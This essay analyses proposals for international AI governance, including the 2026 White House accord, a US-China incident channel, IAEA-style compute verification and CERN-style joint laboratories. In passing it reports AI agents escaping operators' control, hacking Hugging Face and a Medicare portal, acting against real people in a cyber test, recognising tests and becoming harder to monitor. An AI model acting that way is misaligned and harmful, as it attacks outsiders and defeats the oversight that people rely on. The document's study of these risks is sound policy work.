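In 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of outside experts appointed by Guterres, published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The group recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments, supported by a small office in the UN Secretariat. It considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. It said governments might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

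The advisory body examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. A panel and a dialogue open to every member state are a sensible response to this unequal participation. They do much less about the threshold problem, where the difficulty is getting the few governments that have frontier developers in their countries to accept limits.

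Enkenberg has objected that the question of a new agency came before any analysis of gaps in governance. The dates partly support this, since Guterres spoke favourably of an agency inspired by the IAEA in June 2023 but appointed the advisory body only that October. The body's final report did analyse gaps in representation, coordination and implementation, so the criticism fits the early debate better than the report. The order matters because people who start with an agency tend to look for work to give it, when an analysis of the gaps may show that a committee or a change in national law would be enough to fill most of them.

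### Two narrow arrangements from autumn 2026

The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI, but in September 2026 it made one agreement with American companies and another with China. Neither created an international institution.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

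- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

On paper, the accord's controls apply while a company is still training a model, a stage that the EU's Act and the Council of Europe's convention largely leave out. But the accord has little legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalising the industry's self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible laws later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The trade-off between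 breadth and depth appears here too, since the companies accepted wide coverage in a document that nobody can enforce.

The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies then agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They will also "aim" to convene the board committee by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet tested anything.

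The accord could still produce a shared threshold, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. They know the models better than any outside committee and could act quickly. But they would be setting the level at which their own products become too dangerous to sell. The accord gives neither the auditors nor the government the power to stop a release, and it does not bind Chinese developers or American ones that did not sign.

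The agreement with China addresses the rivalry more directly. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips. By the end of that week, the two governments had agreed to create a communication channel for incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Leaving out export controls, the most contentious subject, probably helped them agree, and a comprehensive AI treaty could hardly have done the same.

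The United States and China agreed to the channel before settling how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The two sides also use different terms in public. The White House announced that both governments would call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, refers only to artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026), its bulletin on the agreement.

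In November Bessent described the channel as a way for either country to promptly report serious incidents involving its models, but gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. A few days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel thus needs its own shared threshold for alerts before it can work well. If American officials report every escaped agent and Chinese officials report only those that cause deaths, Washington will learn very little from Beijing's silence.

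The dialogue might help with this. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries planned to share methods for testing models. Officials who have compared tests can more easily agree on what a dangerous result looks like, even if neither government lets the other inspect its laboratories.

Governments can use a channel to share only what they know. If the channel had existed at the time of the Medicare breach, US officials could hardly have passed on an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, and Australia would not have been part of the channel anyway. A law requiring companies to report such incidents to their own governments would improve the channel more than extra staff would.

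### When a gap calls for a new institution

Extending an existing body is often easier than founding a new one, but it can be harder, because changing an organisation's charter usually requires the consent of most or all of its members, including those with no interest in the new task. In 1999 the IAEA's member states approved an amendment to enlarge its board, but a quarter of a century later too few governments had ratified it for it to take effect. If a body works by consensus, a single government can block a new mandate. Founding a separate institution lets the willing states go ahead, as they did with landmines.

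Whether that helps depends on what the institution can achieve without the states that refused. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa Treaty, but the treaty still prevents harm because a country that gives up landmines makes its own territory safer whatever others do. By contrast, an AI agency that lacked both the United States and China would have few frontier developers to oversee, and a dangerous model from either country could affect everyone. The agency's members could refuse to import uncertified models, as Ho and colleagues suggested, and a market the size of Europe's would give companies a reason to cooperate. But an import ban would not protect members from a model that escaped during training.

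A gap in governance therefore justifies a new international institution only under fairly narrow conditions. Governments must want the missing work done, since a new charter cannot make them want it. Existing bodies must face an obstacle that more money or a revised mandate would not remove, such as a member with a veto or committees that cannot keep secrets. The states with frontier developers must also be willing to join, or other states must have enough leverage to influence them from outside. Verification between the United States and China meets the second condition, because neither would trust the other's institute and either could veto a new task for the Security Council, but it does not yet meet the third. There is less reason to found a new body for scientific assessment, because the UN panel already exists and national institutes can develop common tests without another body.

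Premise 5 matters less within one country, because a parliament can give the same powers and budget to an old regulator or a new one. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, since the EU's AI Office and AISI are both new bodies within older institutions. Founding a separate agency makes sense if the obvious host has a conflicting task, such as promoting the AI industry, or if ministers could otherwise change the body's remit with a press release, as Kyle did with AISI's in 2025.

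## An inspection agency modelled on the IAEA

Advocates of a new institution to handle verification between the United States and China usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as generating electricity, and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from those uses to weapons. It calls these checks safeguards.

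### How nuclear safeguards work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. *Treaty Verification*, a tutorial from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the process.

Under IAEA safeguards, a government first records how much uranium and plutonium its plants receive, produce, ship and lose. It then declares to the agency what material it has, where the material is and what it is for, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains. It also submits the designs of its nuclear plants. For a new plant, it must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build, according to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary.

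Inspectors then check the accounts by counting fuel rods and containers, taking their own measurements, and comparing the results with the declaration and the operator's records, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. If a store held 100 kg of plutonium at the last count and has since received 40 kg and shipped 35 kg, the books should show 105 kg. If the inspectors measure 104.8 kg, the missing 0.2 kg is "material unaccounted for". Every measurement has some error, so a small difference does not prove that anyone took anything, but a large one needs an explanation.

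Cameras monitor the stores between visits, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Some equipment sends data to the agency remotely. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its staff carried out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground.

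Most inspections are routine, but the agency can ask for a special one if it thinks a government's information is inadequate. An extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets inspectors visit more places, including some where the government has declared no nuclear material. It was in force in 142 states by September 2024. The protocol was largely a response to Iraq, which had built a secret weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its declared facilities. The IAEA later acknowledged that the system had until then focused mainly on what governments declared.

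If the evidence points to a breach, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can report the country to the UN Security Council. It has reported Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The agency cannot impose economic sanctions or use force.

The frequency of inspections depends partly on how much nuclear material would be dangerous. For each type of material, the IAEA sets a significant quantity, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It also estimates how long a country with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. Uranium's danger depends on its share of the isotope U-235, which enrichment plants increase.

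| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% U-235) | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% U-235) | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months |

The significant quantities are partly a political choice. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that they are not the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA, which is already short of money, adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes an earlier proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium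 by a factor of about eight. Governments have run an inspection system for decades without settling how large these quantities should be.

### What the steps would look like for AI

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to nuclear material. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, gives two reasons for monitoring them: frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute, and the data centres that supply it are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Chips also come from fewer companies than the goods that nuclear exporters control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

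| IAEA step | AI counterpart | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A government declares its nuclear material | A government declares its advanced chips and data centres | The same chips do countless harmless jobs |
| It submits the design of a new plant | A developer gives notice of a large training run | A run can change course after it starts |
| Inspectors compare the accounts with the stock | Inspectors compare a chip register with the machines | A count shows where the chips are, but not what they compute |
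| Seals and cameras watch the stores | Monitoring hardware confirms what the chips are doing | Engineers still have to build much of this hardware |
| Inspectors visit plants | Inspectors visit data centres and test models | They may see commercial or military secrets |
| Uranium reaches 20% enrichment | A model crosses a compute or capability threshold | Compute is only a proxy for danger, and capability tests are immature |
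| The Board refers a breach to the Security Council | An AI agency's board does the same | The United States and China can veto any action |

A training run resembles uranium enrichment in that it turns a widely available input into something more dangerous. But AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the instruments that distinguish 19% enrichment from 21%, because no instrument measures how close a model is to helping someone make a pathogen. They would have to rely on the kind of test that some models can now recognise.

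The nuclear thresholds are also stable because they depend on physics. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is today, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as developers find better methods. If that compute halved every year, an agency would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years to cover the same capability. More developers would then come under inspection, and the agency would have to choose, as the IAEA does, between a larger budget and a threshold it knows is too high.

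A finished model is even harder to account for because it is a file. Someone can copy it and leave the original in place, so inspectors cannot track models by checking inventories, as they do with plutonium. Their best chance of stopping a forbidden model is during training, which takes months for the largest systems.

The most serious mismatch is in who has to accept inspection. NPT safeguards are compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, let the IAEA inspect only the facilities they volunteer. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, both among those five. The IAEA's experience in almost 200 other countries is poor evidence that either would agree to mandatory inspection.

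Direct treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent than the IAEA for inspections between great powers. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases for years without an international agency. This counts against premise 6 in the case where verification matters most, because two rivals might do better to inspect each other than to found a global organisation.

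### What the proposals would inspect

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability or compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. Companies would first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries would then make it law.

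OpenAI's leaders wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. This division of responsibility applies premise 1. They did not specify what would happen to a company or government that broke the rules. They also considered the risks of 2023's AI systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would not have covered OpenAI's own products at first.

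Belfield's plan is more detailed. National regulators would check companies, and an International AI Agency would check that the national rules were adequate and that governments enforced them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and share its benefits. It would begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with their practice, then try remote monitoring, and finally send auditors into data centres. In one remote method, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip is doing undeclared work, without revealing what that work is.

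Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's rules could import the most advanced chips. Exporters could cut off violators without a Security Council vote, which makes this penalty the plan's best feature. But it would have no effect on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, and less effect on China as Chinese factories improved. Like the NPT, it would put the most pressure on countries that are not at the frontier.

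Belfield would build the agency out of existing national AI institutes and the AI summits that governments have held since 2023. This makes founding a new body more like linking existing ones, though Belfield warns that the process may take decades.

The number of sites need not be an obstacle for an AI inspectorate. Belfield expects frontier rules to cover only five to ten large companies, while the IAEA checked more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. However, each visit to an AI company might be much harder than a visit to a nuclear site.

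Two later proposals would slow AI development as well as inspect it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a complete draft treaty. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, verification might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

The other is "Plan A", in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. They recommend the plan but do not expect governments to follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, make all AI research public, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

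Inspectors under Plan A would mostly monitor compute. They would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan, explains that any data centre that trains AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and that somebody would have to be able to prove it was running the code it claimed to run. The summary allows one to two years to develop the verification technology.

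The 98.5% figure would still leave out 300,000 advanced chips if the world had 20 million. Whether that was enough for a dangerous training run would depend on how efficient training had become, so the plan has the same problem of a moving threshold. It assumes that compute nobody can track will not become feasible for about ten years.

A serious breach would bring a far harsher response than a loss of imports. Larsen and colleagues want governments to enter deliberately into "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. If each side can destroy the other's data centres, neither gains much by breaking the deal. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, counts this among the plan's central mechanisms, alongside monitored data centres and open research.

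Somebody would still have to decide whether a breach had occurred. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A covers visible compute and mutual destruction in detail but includes almost nothing on decision procedures. This omission matters more here than in the other proposals because a wrong accusation could lead to an attack. Under Belfield's plan, a country wrongly accused by inspectors would lose some chip imports until somebody corrected the error.

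### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

In June 2023 two researchers at Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, rejected the comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023). They argued that governments founded the IAEA because they already knew what nuclear weapons could do. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown it, and scientists could calculate the effects of a larger war. For AI, they wrote, there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk, and fear of one was drawing attention away from harms already affecting minorities and poorer countries.

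The incidents of 2026 answer part of this argument, since it is no longer hypothetical that AI systems sometimes get out of their operators' control and attack outsiders. That year, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people.

But none of these incidents demonstrated the danger of AI as clearly as Hiroshima demonstrated the danger of nuclear weapons. Nobody died in the Medicare breach, and there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of mass death from an incident like a hacked website. The danger is better known than it was in 2023 but still hard to measure.

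Governments may not need a precise measurement before they act. The dispute over significant quantities suggests that inspectors can work with a number that experts consider wrong by a factor of eight, if governments accept it. According to Stanciuc, the leaders who raised the idea of an oversight body in September 2026 also called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. This suggests that agreement on the danger can grow faster than scientific understanding of it. Any number for AI would be harder to defend, though, because nuclear experts disagree only about how much plutonium makes a bomb, while AI experts also disagree about which capability would lead to a catastrophe.

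The same incidents expose a weakness that Afina and Lewis did not discuss. Safeguards are designed to catch a government that deliberately diverts nuclear material. In the Medicare case, a known company lost control of an agent during work it had approved, presumably on chips that were where they should have been, so even a perfect register of the world's chips would have shown nothing unusual.

In nuclear terms this was a safety failure, and the IAEA is weaker on safety than on safeguards. It writes safety standards, but they do not bind most countries, and its review teams visit power stations by invitation. It also runs an emergency centre that shares information quickly in a crisis. An AI agency with only the IAEA's safeguards powers would therefore have missed the worst publicly known incidents of 2026. To detect them, it would need either the power to inspect how companies supervise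 their AI agents or compulsory incident reports.

Afina and Lewis also objected that AI is software. Nuclear weapons require rare materials that leave measurable traces, while a program can spread anywhere, especially if its developer publishes it. Belfield replied that the objection applies to a finished model but not to making one. He projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. This is a good reply as long as frontier models need data centres of that size. Belfield conceded that the plan would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms or new training methods removed that need.

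Experts disagree about whether verification would work. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy said in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that it is practically impossible because the most advanced work is secret and the technology has so many users. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that inspectors could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would involve installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides had checked.

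These two views conflict less than they seem to. Kozyulin was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, which would cover every user of a technology that people can build into almost anything. The Oxford finding concerns a small number of very large buildings. An agency might therefore be able to verify a limit on frontier training but not a ban on dangerous uses.

The analogy between AI and nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts critics' points that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that its progress is fast and hard to predict, but finds that many writers do not need the two technologies to be alike. They use nuclear history for its concepts, for its warnings, and as proof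 that governments have seriously considered radical ideas.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is one warning for this model. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. According to one analysis in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

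China could easily see Belfield's chip agreement as a new Baruch Plan, because it builds on export controls that the United States already uses against China, and the same paper proposes a joint AI project for America and its allies. Hatz is right that historical contrasts can be instructive, but this is a reason to study the IAEA rather than copy it.

### Breaches that nobody could punish

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes what happened when inspectors or governments found breaches by Iran, Syria and Russia. The Iranian case involved the IAEA, and the other two involved the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a similar agency that can order an inspection at 12 hours' notice.

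Whistleblowers revealed in the early 2000s that Iran had a secret nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors then established that the country had broken its obligations, and the agency's Board reported it to the Security Council. After sanctions and long negotiations, a deal took effect in 2016 under which Iran limited its programme and accepted intensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, which greatly weakened the agreement. Wasil takes this as evidence that enforcement depends heavily on the politics of the great powers.

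After Wasil wrote, the IAEA Board again found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2025). A year after the attacks, they still could not inspect the damaged ones, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Euronews' *IAEA chief* (2026) quotes Grossi insisting that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen". In early September the agency was still worried about its lack of access, Radio Farda's *آژانس بین‌المللی انرژی اتمی* reported in Persian.

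The attacks left inspectors knowing less about some of the most sensitive material. Plan A faces a similar risk, because an attack on a data centre could end the inspections that would show whether the threat had passed.

The OPCW withdrew some of Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding that Syria had violated the ban on chemical weapons. Russia, Syria's ally, blocked tougher measures in the Security Council.

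Syria also had an unresolved case at the IAEA, over a building that Israel bombed in 2007. The agency later concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. The Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011, but the Council took no action. The agency kept the case open until a new Syrian government came to power that wanted to settle it. *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues* (Hadawe, 2026) reported that this government had agreed on practical steps to do so.

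The US government concluded in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. The United States imposed sanctions, and Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council. Wasil noted that the OPCW had not formally investigated the alleged violations. The OPCW had a strong legal power to inspect, but somebody had to be willing to use it against a nuclear-armed state.

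The Iran deal did include one way around the veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. This "snapback" meant Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. The earlier resolutions were back in effect by November 2025, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA Board, though Russia and China dispute this. An AI treaty could include the same device, but the United States and China would have to agree to give up their vetoes over sanctions for their own breaches.

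### What detection alone is worth

A government can expect to lose by breaking an agreement if the chance of getting caught, *p*, multiplied by the penalty, *C*, is greater than the gain from the breach, *G*. Inspectors raise *p*, but other governments determine *C*. Because *p* cannot exceed 1, better inspection cannot deter a breach if the penalty is smaller than the gain. For example, if the penalty is half the gain and inspectors catch 90% of breaches, the expected penalty is only 0.45*G*. If the penalty is three times the gain, catching half of breaches is enough, because the expected penalty is 1.5*G*.

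This simple sum leaves out much of the value of detection, which gives other countries time to respond in their own way even if the Security Council does nothing. The conversion times in the IAEA's glossary are estimates of how short that time might be. If inspectors discovered a forbidden AI training run one month into a four-month schedule, countries would have three months for pressure and negotiation. They would have almost no time if inspectors discovered it after training had finished, because copies of the model might already exist.

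Inspections also let an honest government prove it has nothing to hide. If Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is secretly racing towards superintelligence, it may abandon its own precautions to keep up. A credible report that no such project exists could prevent that without any punishment, and both governments have reason to want one. But this works only if leaders accept the report. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. There was no such programme, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later.

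The IAEA's record of detecting breaches is mixed. Afina and Lewis, who oppose an AI version, call its safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. They credit the agency with helping to reverse every breach it discovered except North Korea's, though they wrote that before the attacks on Iran. In 1992 the agency's analysis of samples showed that North Korea's account of its plutonium could not be right, but the country still tested a bomb 14 years later. In Iran, inspectors confirmed what whistleblowers had already reported. An AI agreement should therefore protect employees who report breaches, which each country could do by law without waiting for an agency.

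Detection by itself may be more useful between the United States and China than it was in Syria. Each country has its own chip policies, companies and intelligence services, so neither would need the Security Council in order to respond. But a confirmed breach by one side might persuade the other to drop its limits and race, and the agreement could collapse within weeks. Even so, a government is better placed if it learns of a breach from inspectors than if it finds out when the finished model appears.

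Rivals still need a trusted inspector when they want to make peace. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency was ready to verify any new agreement between the United States and Iran, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026). The agency could make that offer because it already had inspectors, equipment and years of records. A new AI agency would start with none of these, which is a reason to develop inspection skills before there is a treaty to verify.

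Some of that work can begin without an institution. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Officials from the two countries could test monitoring hardware together in one data centre that contained no secrets. If the trial failed, they would have found out without losing much, and if it worked, they could decide whether a treaty between them was enough or whether other countries needed an agency too.

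## A joint laboratory modelled on CERN

Joint tests of monitoring hardware would temporarily put American and Chinese officials in one data centre. Some proposals go much further and would have governments run a permanent joint AI laboratory. They usually use the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but the laboratories they describe would do quite different jobs.

### How CERN works

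CERN pools money for machines that no European country wanted to pay for alone. Governments agreed in February 1952 to plan a joint laboratory, opened a treaty for signature in July 1953 and brought it into force in September 1954, according to CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). The process took about 31 months, a year less than it took to set up the IAEA.

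CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. For 2026, Germany owed 252 million Swiss francs, a fifth of the total, and Estonia owed 2 million, according to CERN's list of contributions. Each member has one vote on the Council, which decides policy and approves research programmes. Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay 58% of members' contributions and have 4 of the 25 votes.

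| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Most matters | A simple majority of the members voting |
| Budget | Two-thirds of the members voting |
| New accelerator programme, or choice of a Director-General | Two-thirds of all members, now 17 of 25 |
| Admission of a new member | All members |
| Change to the treaty | Written acceptance by all members |

The Council relies on specialists for the details. CERN reports that the Council approved the draft budget for 2027 on the advice of its scientific and finance committees.

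CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. The laboratory does no military work, and it must publish its results or make them generally available. But a member need not share information if it thinks sharing would harm its security. If an AI laboratory had the same clause, the US government could withhold the models that other members had joined to study.

CERN also has no commercial competitors. The Council approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994. The collider started up in 2008 and is still the most powerful in the world. An AI laboratory that took 14 years to build its computers would be out of date by the time it opened.

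### Three proposals with one name

The most modest proposal is a laboratory for safety research only, which Ho and colleagues call the AI Safety Project. It would get its models through agreements with the leading developers. Its researchers would look for ways to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse, which could reduce both loss of control and deliberate attacks if developers adopted their findings. Ho and colleagues describe safety research as a public good that may be underfunded by default. They suggest that the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups could start the project and admit others later.

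They also have answers to the two problems they raised, the loss of safety researchers from the companies and access to models. Researchers could hold posts at a company and the laboratory at once. Some tests need only the access that paying customers have. Studying a model's inner workings requires the model itself, but an older one may be enough. That last answer looks weaker now than in 2023. AISI has found newer models harder to monitor, so results from an older model may not hold for its successor. The laboratory also could not make any company use what it discovered.

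A second proposal, Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative, would share AI itself and affect catastrophic risk indirectly. A government with assured access to advanced models would have less fear of falling behind, so it might have less reason to race. The Collaborative could also let experts study dangerous capabilities before they became widespread, and use its models to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure.

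The first of these effects is probably small in the countries where it matters most, the United States and China, because they already have frontier developers. A shared facility would mainly reassure countries that were not leading the race. The defensive work seems more useful, but the same models could help attackers, so Ho and colleagues accept that the Collaborative might have to exclude governments likely to use AI for war.

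The third proposal is a secure laboratory that would be the only one allowed to do the most dangerous research. Wasil describes two versions. Hogarth, AISI's chair, proposed an "Island" where an international team would study superintelligence in a highly secure facility. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called a "CERN for AI" the best path for the "final few years" of work towards artificial general intelligence. Both versions depend on a ban on such research everywhere else, which someone, such as an AI agency's inspectors, would have to enforce.

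Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) developed the idea in more detail in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Member governments would order cloud providers to block any training run above a set size, and only the consortium could exceed it. The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A ban at that level today would cover many models that companies already sell, though narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

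The consortium's researchers would first try to build models that were as capable as existing ones and provably safe. If they succeeded, they would move slowly towards more capable models; otherwise they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. They would work in separate compartments, on computers with no connection to the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets.

This laboratory would reduce the risk of loss of control mainly by giving researchers time. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also recommends the consortium, argues that a global cap on compute would let the laboratory do safety research without being drawn into a race. The laboratory would reduce misuse by keeping the most dangerous models in one guarded place. Hassabis described these two dangers in an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

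Most of the benefit comes from the ban, however. If governments could enforce it, dangerous training would stop even without the laboratory. The laboratory would use the time gained for research, and give countries that abandon their own projects a share in the results. Wasil points out that nobody knows how long the research would take, or whether political tensions would leave the laboratory 10 years or 50.

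Hassabis has since suggested a way to gain time without a joint laboratory. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed an American standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. Companies would give it their frontier models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, and it could coordinate a slowdown among them if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants a more "systematic" approach to regulation. He may still favour a joint laboratory for the last stage, but the standards body would require much less of governments and companies because each company would keep its own research.

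### What it costs to stay at the frontier

CERN's members and associate members owed about 1.28 billion Swiss francs for 2026, or $1.6 billion if a franc is worth $1.25. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). On that measure its costs were about $20.9 billion, or $1.6 billion a week, which is about as much as CERN collects from governments in a year.

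The comparison overstates what research costs, because OpenAI's spending also covers running its products for a very large number of customers. It also slightly understates CERN's resources, because outside universities and institutes pay for much of the equipment in its experiments. But even if a public laboratory could stay at the frontier on a quarter of OpenAI's spending, it would need about $21 billion a year, or about 13 times CERN's budget. Under CERN's 2026 scale of contributions, Germany would owe $4.3 billion of that and Britain $3.2 billion, which is more than 30 times what Britain gave AISI in 2025.

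The laboratory would be easier to fund if the United States and China joined, but if contributions followed national income, those two would pay most of the cost. Neither seems likely to accept that in return for one vote among 27. CERN's treaty lets the Council cap what any member pays towards a programme, but a cap would shift the cost back to the other members.

A safety laboratory can avoid most of this expense by borrowing models, though it then depends on the companies' willingness to lend them. A facility that shares AI has to buy it from the companies or keep up with them. The exclusive laboratory would have no competitor to outspend, because the ban would stop anyone else from advancing the frontier. But the ban would also cut off the sales and investment that now pay for frontier research, and governments would have to replace that money, at least until the laboratory produced something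 of commercial value.

### The European Union's plans

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has compared more than one plan to CERN. In July 2024 she promised a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does. In February 2025 she described a programme of AI gigafactories, large computing centres to be built with public and private money, as "akin to a CERN for AI". That November the Commission started a €107 million pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute that brings together computing power, data and researchers from across Europe.

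The gigafactories are by far the largest of these plans. Von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026 that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). OpenAI would spend more than that in six months at its third-quarter rate of spending.

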